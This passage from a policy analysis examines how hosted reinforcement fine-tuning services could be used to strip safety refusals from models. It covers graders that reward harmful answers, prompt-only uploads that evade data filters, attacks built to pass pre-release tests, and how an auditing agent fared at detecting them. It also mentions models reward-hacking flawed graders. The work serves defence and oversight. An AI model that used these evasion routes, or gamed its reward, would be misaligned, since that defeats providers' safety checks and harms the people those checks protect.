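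The provider's computers then generate the rollouts. OpenAI publishes a log entry from a real 20-step job. In one step, the model wrote about 500 answers in 12 minutes, with an average of 3,330 tokens of reasoning before each one. If the other steps were similar, the job produced about 10,000 rollouts and 33 million tokens of reasoning in four hours. That is more than the AdvBench runs by Russinovich and colleagues usually needed and less than half of what Liu and colleagues used on Llama-3, so an ordinary hosted job is about the size of the published attacks. It costs much more than a supervised attack. OpenAI charged $100 per hour of training in 2025, so a job like this would cost roughly $400, while Qi and colleagues paid less than 20 cents to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023.

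After scoring the answers, the provider's system updates the weights. The customer can follow the average score, pause the job to try out the model, and resume it. Microsoft also lets the customer choose how often the system evaluates the model, how much computing it uses to explore different answers, and how much the model reasons. None of these settings controls the penalty for diverging from the reference model, so the provider can make that penalty strong enough to limit the effect of a harmful reward, though this would make the service somewhat less useful to honest customers.

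When training ends, OpenAI runs the same 13-category harm test that it runs after preference training. If the model fails, OpenAI tells the customer which categories caused the failure. OpenAI also screens the snapshot from a paused job before anyone can use it, so pausing does not avoid the test. Microsoft also evaluates a paused job's checkpoint before the customer can deploy it.

The customer never receives the finished model's weights, so every later request to it also passes through the provider. OpenAI promised in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) to keep running automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and to monitor how customers use them.

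### Prompts without answers

Reinforcement fine-tuning services may widen the attack surface (the set of places where an attacker can reach a model), partly because they let an attacker avoid uploading harmful answers. In a plain supervised attack on a hosted model, the customer has to upload such answers, and a filter can look for them. In a reward-based attack, the customer uploads only requests, so that filter has nothing to find.

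The provider can still screen the prompts. Most of those in the published attacks came from safety benchmarks and are openly harmful, and providers already run tools that recognise such prompts in ordinary chat. OpenAI's moderation tool used only the wording of the questions to flag the malicious ones that Feng and colleagues kept for WMDP-evil.

Screening prompts probably isn't enough, though. The single request that Russinovich and colleagues used was relatively mild, and preference training can weaken refusals even with harmless requests. A provider that blocked every prompt this mild would also block a lot of legitimate work, such as training a model to enforce a content policy, a use that OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends.

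Reinforcement fine-tuning makes it easier for attackers to avoid uploading harmful text, but supervised attackers had already found ways to do so. By 2025, researchers had several supervised attacks in which each training example looked harmless by itself. Egler, Schulman and Carlini ran eight of them through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and all eight got past its checks.

### A harmful aim in the grader

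The second part of the case concerns the scoring rule. A customer who can write any grader can reward any behaviour, including harmful answers.

A provider can read the grader and limit what it can do. Microsoft runs Python graders in a sandbox with no network access, one processor core, 2 GB of memory and a two-minute limit. A program that small can compare strings or check a calculation, but it can't run a large language model. It could reward answers that contain no refusal phrases, but then rambling would score as well as a useful answer. Distinguishing a useful harmful answer from nonsense almost certainly requires a capable model as judge. Microsoft lets customers choose that judge only from a short list of models it hosts, and they have to write the judging instructions in plain language. Customers can still pursue a harmful aim, but they have to state it where the provider can read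 it.

The provider cannot count on the grader model to refuse to score harmful answers, since Russinovich and colleagues used a commercial model with safety training to score them. The provider would have to read the grader's instructions, which takes little work because each job has one grader, however many rollouts it produces.

Reading a grader's instructions would work less well when the reward never mentions harm. Some of the graders that made o3-mini misaligned in OpenAI's experiment asked only for inaccurate answers on subjects such as car maintenance, so a reviewer looking for violence or crime would have found nothing. A reviewer might still ask why a customer wanted wrong answers, but some customers have good reasons, such as wanting a model that writes plausible wrong options for an exam or plays a confused student.

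An honest customer can also write a grader that has a loophole. OpenAI warns that a model may learn to score well without giving correct answers, and advises customers to inspect its answers before deploying it. Microsoft tells customers to suspect a flaw in the grader if the average scores on the training and validation prompts differ widely. Providers therefore have reason to check graders for mistakes as well as malice, and the check on reward functions proposed in *Bait* could in principle do both.

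### Harmful text that appears only in training

Third, the harmful text doesn't exist until training begins. The model writes it, the judge scores it, and the customer may never have to read it. If a provider screens the uploaded file and tests the finished model, neither check covers that text.

But the provider's own system generates and scores the model's answers during training, so the provider could inspect all of them. OpenAI's service automatically saves the prompts, sampled answers and grader outputs each time it evaluates the model on the validation set. With supervised fine-tuning, a person reading the training data has to guess what the model will learn from it. Here, the answers show what the model is already learning, and the scores show which behaviour the customer is rewarding. If harmful answers keep getting the highest scores, that is strong evidence of an attack, whatever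 the prompts look like.

Checking the final answers would cost little. In OpenAI's published log, the judge read an average of 241 tokens per answer, including its instructions, so a moderation model could read the same answers for about the same price. Checking the model's reasoning would cost far more, because it ran to more than 3,000 tokens per answer, but it may still be worth doing because the reasoning models that Liu and colleagues attacked planned their harmful answers in their reasoning.

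The provider can see every rollout, but the checks OpenAI describes come before and after training rather than during it. Screening during training would need a rule for handling harmful rollouts, since a model that a customer is training to be safer will also produce some. The useful signal is whether harmful rollouts get higher scores than harmless ones, which a filter on the text alone would miss.

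### Testing the finished model

Even if the earlier checks fail, the provider can still test the fine-tuned model and refuse to release it. This is the strongest reply to the argument because it doesn't depend on how the attack worked. A model that has lost its refusals should answer harmful test requests, whether it lost them through supervised training, reversed preferences or rewards.

This test would catch the published reward-based attacks fairly easily, because they removed refusals so broadly. But an attacker who knew about the test would aim for a model that passed it, and the eight supervised attacks in the study by Egler and colleagues show that this is possible. Some of the attacked models seemed relatively safe when asked ordinary harmful questions, and gave harmful answers mainly to requests in the form used in their training.

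A test of refusals also can't detect new dangerous skill, because a model that has become much better at a hazardous subject may still refuse the test questions. The subject of a job doesn't show whether it is dangerous either, since honest customers work in the same fields as dangerous ones. Microsoft includes chemistry and biology packages in its sandbox for Python graders and medical exam questions in its sample projects. To check whether a job had added dangerous skill, a provider would have to test the model on hard tasks in the job's field before and after training, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Doing that for every customer would be expensive.

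### An auditor for fine-tuning jobs

A provider could also combine the checks by having a language model investigate each job before the provider releases the result, as in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025). The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, had tools to read the training data, question the model as it was before and after training, run a benchmark of harmful requests, and write Python code. It could also rewrite the benchmark questions to match patterns in the training data, which matters most for models that misbehave only when someone asks in a particular way. It ended each audit by giving the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

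The team tested the auditor on 13 fine-tuned models, eight from attacks and five from harmless training. They audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. With all its tools, the auditor detected 56.2% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. The table gives the detection rates for several sets of tools.

| Auditor's tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
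|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Reading training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, questions, tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of all the data | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The headline figure is fragile. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false positive rate means one false alarm. The last three rows are almost equal at a 5% false positive rate, but at 1% they range from 4.2% to 56.2%, depending on how high one or two harmless jobs happened to score. A provider that wanted no false alarms would do much better with the simpler tools in the third row. Egler and colleagues also chose the best of nine sets of tools, and its cut-off score, using the same audits they reported results on, so the chosen set could do worse on new jobs.

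Several auditors working together may be more reliable. In another test, ten auditors each investigated a job using only two of the tools, and a lead auditor read their reports and gave the final score. This raised the detection rate at zero false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%.

Even if the auditor's false-alarm rate were really 1%, that would be awkward for a large service. Suppose customers run 100,000 jobs and 100 of them are attacks. An auditor with these rates would catch 56 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in nineteen would be real. Human reviewers could probably handle 1,000 cases, but the provider could not simply block every flagged job. Some false alarms in the experiment were partly right, because harmless training had weakened the model's refusals. The researchers write that attackers could still often evade the auditor.

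Egler and colleagues mention reinforcement fine-tuning services as part of the problem, but all 13 models in their test came from supervised training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The 56.2% therefore can't be carried over to reward-based attacks. The training data was one of the auditor's most useful sources of evidence, and in a reinforcement job it would contain prompts but no answers. However, the auditor could also read the grader and the rollouts, which don't exist in a supervised job. Repeating the test with attacked and harmless reinforcement jobs could show which difference matters more.

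### What each service offers

The services differ in which models they train and in how freely the customer can score answers. The table draws on June 2026 documentation from OpenAI and Microsoft, and on *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, an August 2026 document from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Tinker is a training service that Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025.

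| Service | Models | Who can train | How the customer can score answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o4-mini | Existing active customers, until 6 January 2027 | Text comparison, Python code, an OpenAI model, or a mixture |
| Microsoft Foundry | o4-mini, GPT-5 | Customers in general for o4-mini; by invitation for GPT-5 | Text comparison, sandboxed Python, a listed OpenAI model, or a mixture; the customer's own server in private preview |
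| Amazon Bedrock | Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3 32B | Bedrock customers | Code in AWS Lambda, or a model hosted on Bedrock |
| Tinker | Open-weight models | Anyone who signs up, since December 2025 | Anything the customer's own program can compute |

OpenAI's service has nearly disappeared. By June 2026, OpenAI was winding down its whole fine-tuning platform, according to its documentation, and offered only o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions. In November, OpenAI no longer listed them among its upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with their having shut down. If so, existing customers can still create training jobs until January but have no model left for reinforcement fine-tuning. The remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, used for supervised fine-tuning, shut down on 14 January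 2027, along with customers' fine-tuned versions of them.

OpenAI's public timeline gives dates for the closure but no reasons. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models follow instructions better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning." None of the quoted reasons concerns misuse. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for improving model results without retraining, so Tessl has a commercial interest in this explanation, though the quoted words are OpenAI's own. Sawers also reports that OpenAI will not add new models to the platform during the wind-down.

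Microsoft, by contrast, is expanding its reinforcement fine-tuning service. In April 2026, it made o4-mini training cheaper and available in more parts of the world, and added GPT-4.1 models as judges (Microsoft, 2026). In May it released reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, but only to customers it invites. Requiring an invitation is a crude but useful safeguard, because Microsoft can find out who the customer is before a job exists. Microsoft also pauses any reinforcement job that reaches $5,000 in training and grading costs. The pause protects customers from large bills but does little to stop a determined attacker, because the customer can resume the job with no further cost limit.

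In 2025, Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* described checks for harmful content in both the training data and the outputs of fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 models. Microsoft's evaluation of paused checkpoints suggests that reinforcement jobs go through similar checks.

On Bedrock, a customer can score answers with a program in Lambda, AWS's service for running customers' code. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* also describes using Bedrock-hosted models as judges, and templates for common tasks. Because Bedrock runs the customer's code during training, the customer must grant it permissions that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't need, according to AWS's *Access and security for Amazon Nova models*. In its launch post, AWS promised that training data and custom models remain private and that it won't use them to improve public models. This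 confidentiality promise doesn't rule out automatic screening for abuse, but inspecting every rollout is in tension with the privacy a customer is paying for.

Bedrock's service adds little risk for two of its three models, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B, because anyone can already download them and train them without a provider. The service saves an attacker from having to find hardware, but the provider might notice the misuse. Amazon does not release the weights of Nova 2 Lite, so for that model the service gives customers access that they would not otherwise have.

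### Writing the training loop

Tinker gives customers much more control. The customer writes the training program and runs it on their own computer. The program uses Thinking Machines' servers to generate answers from a model, scores the answers by any method the customer chooses, and sends the servers instructions for updating the weights. The customer can therefore use any judge, change the algorithm, drop the divergence penalty or mix reinforcement with supervised training. Of these options, Microsoft's menu of graders allows only a choice among approved judges.

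Thinking Machines doesn't see the scoring rule, so it can't read a customer's judging instructions, which state the aim in plain language and would be the easiest evidence to interpret. But its servers generate the rollouts and receive each answer back with a weight that sets how strongly to reinforce it. If a program keeps assigning high weights to harmful answers, the provider can see that pattern on its servers without the grader.

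The later checks are weaker because customers can download the weights they have trained, after which the provider can't monitor how anyone uses the model. Any test before release would have to happen before the download, and the original version of the model was public anyway. This freedom adds less harm because the original weights are open, so an attacker with rented processors could run the same training elsewhere. Tinker makes that easier, particularly for very large open models that need many processors at once, and it removes most of the engineering work.

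So far, the least restrictive service trains only open models, and the services for closed models mostly restrict the grader. But Lambda code on Bedrock can score answers from Nova 2 Lite, a closed model, although AWS hosts that code. Microsoft is testing graders that run on a customer's own server. Microsoft would still generate the rollouts, but it would receive only a score for each one and would not see how the customer produced it. If that option spreads to closed models, providers will have to rely more on inspecting rollouts and testing finished models, which are the checks with the least published evidence for this kind of training.

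The closed models these services offer are also old. OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and it now recommends replacing GPT-5 with GPT-6.1 Sol. An attacker who succeeded on one of these services would get a model well behind the newest ones. This limits the present risk, but providers could choose to offer newer models at any time.

### What nobody has measured

No one appears to have published measurements of a reward-based attack that a customer ran on a hosted closed model. *HarmRLVR* and the attacks by Feng and colleagues and by Russinovich and colleagues all used models with public weights. The nearest experiment is OpenAI's own on o3-mini, but OpenAI has full access to that model, did not have to get past the screening a customer would face, and did not measure compliance with harmful requests.

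Concern about closed models therefore rests on two separate findings. Supervised attacks got through a commercial provider's checks in 2025, and reward-based attacks remove refusals from open models of up to 20 billion parameters. It would be surprising if closed models were immune to a method that works on so many open ones. But the success rate on a hosted service also depends on the provider's screening, choice of algorithm, divergence penalty strength and pre-release testing, and nobody outside the providers knows how these work together.

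The providers could test their checks most easily, by running the published attacks against their own services and reporting how many jobs each check stopped. An outside team would need a provider's consent and probably a closed model other than o4-mini on OpenAI's platform, which leaves Microsoft's service or Nova 2 Lite on Amazon's.
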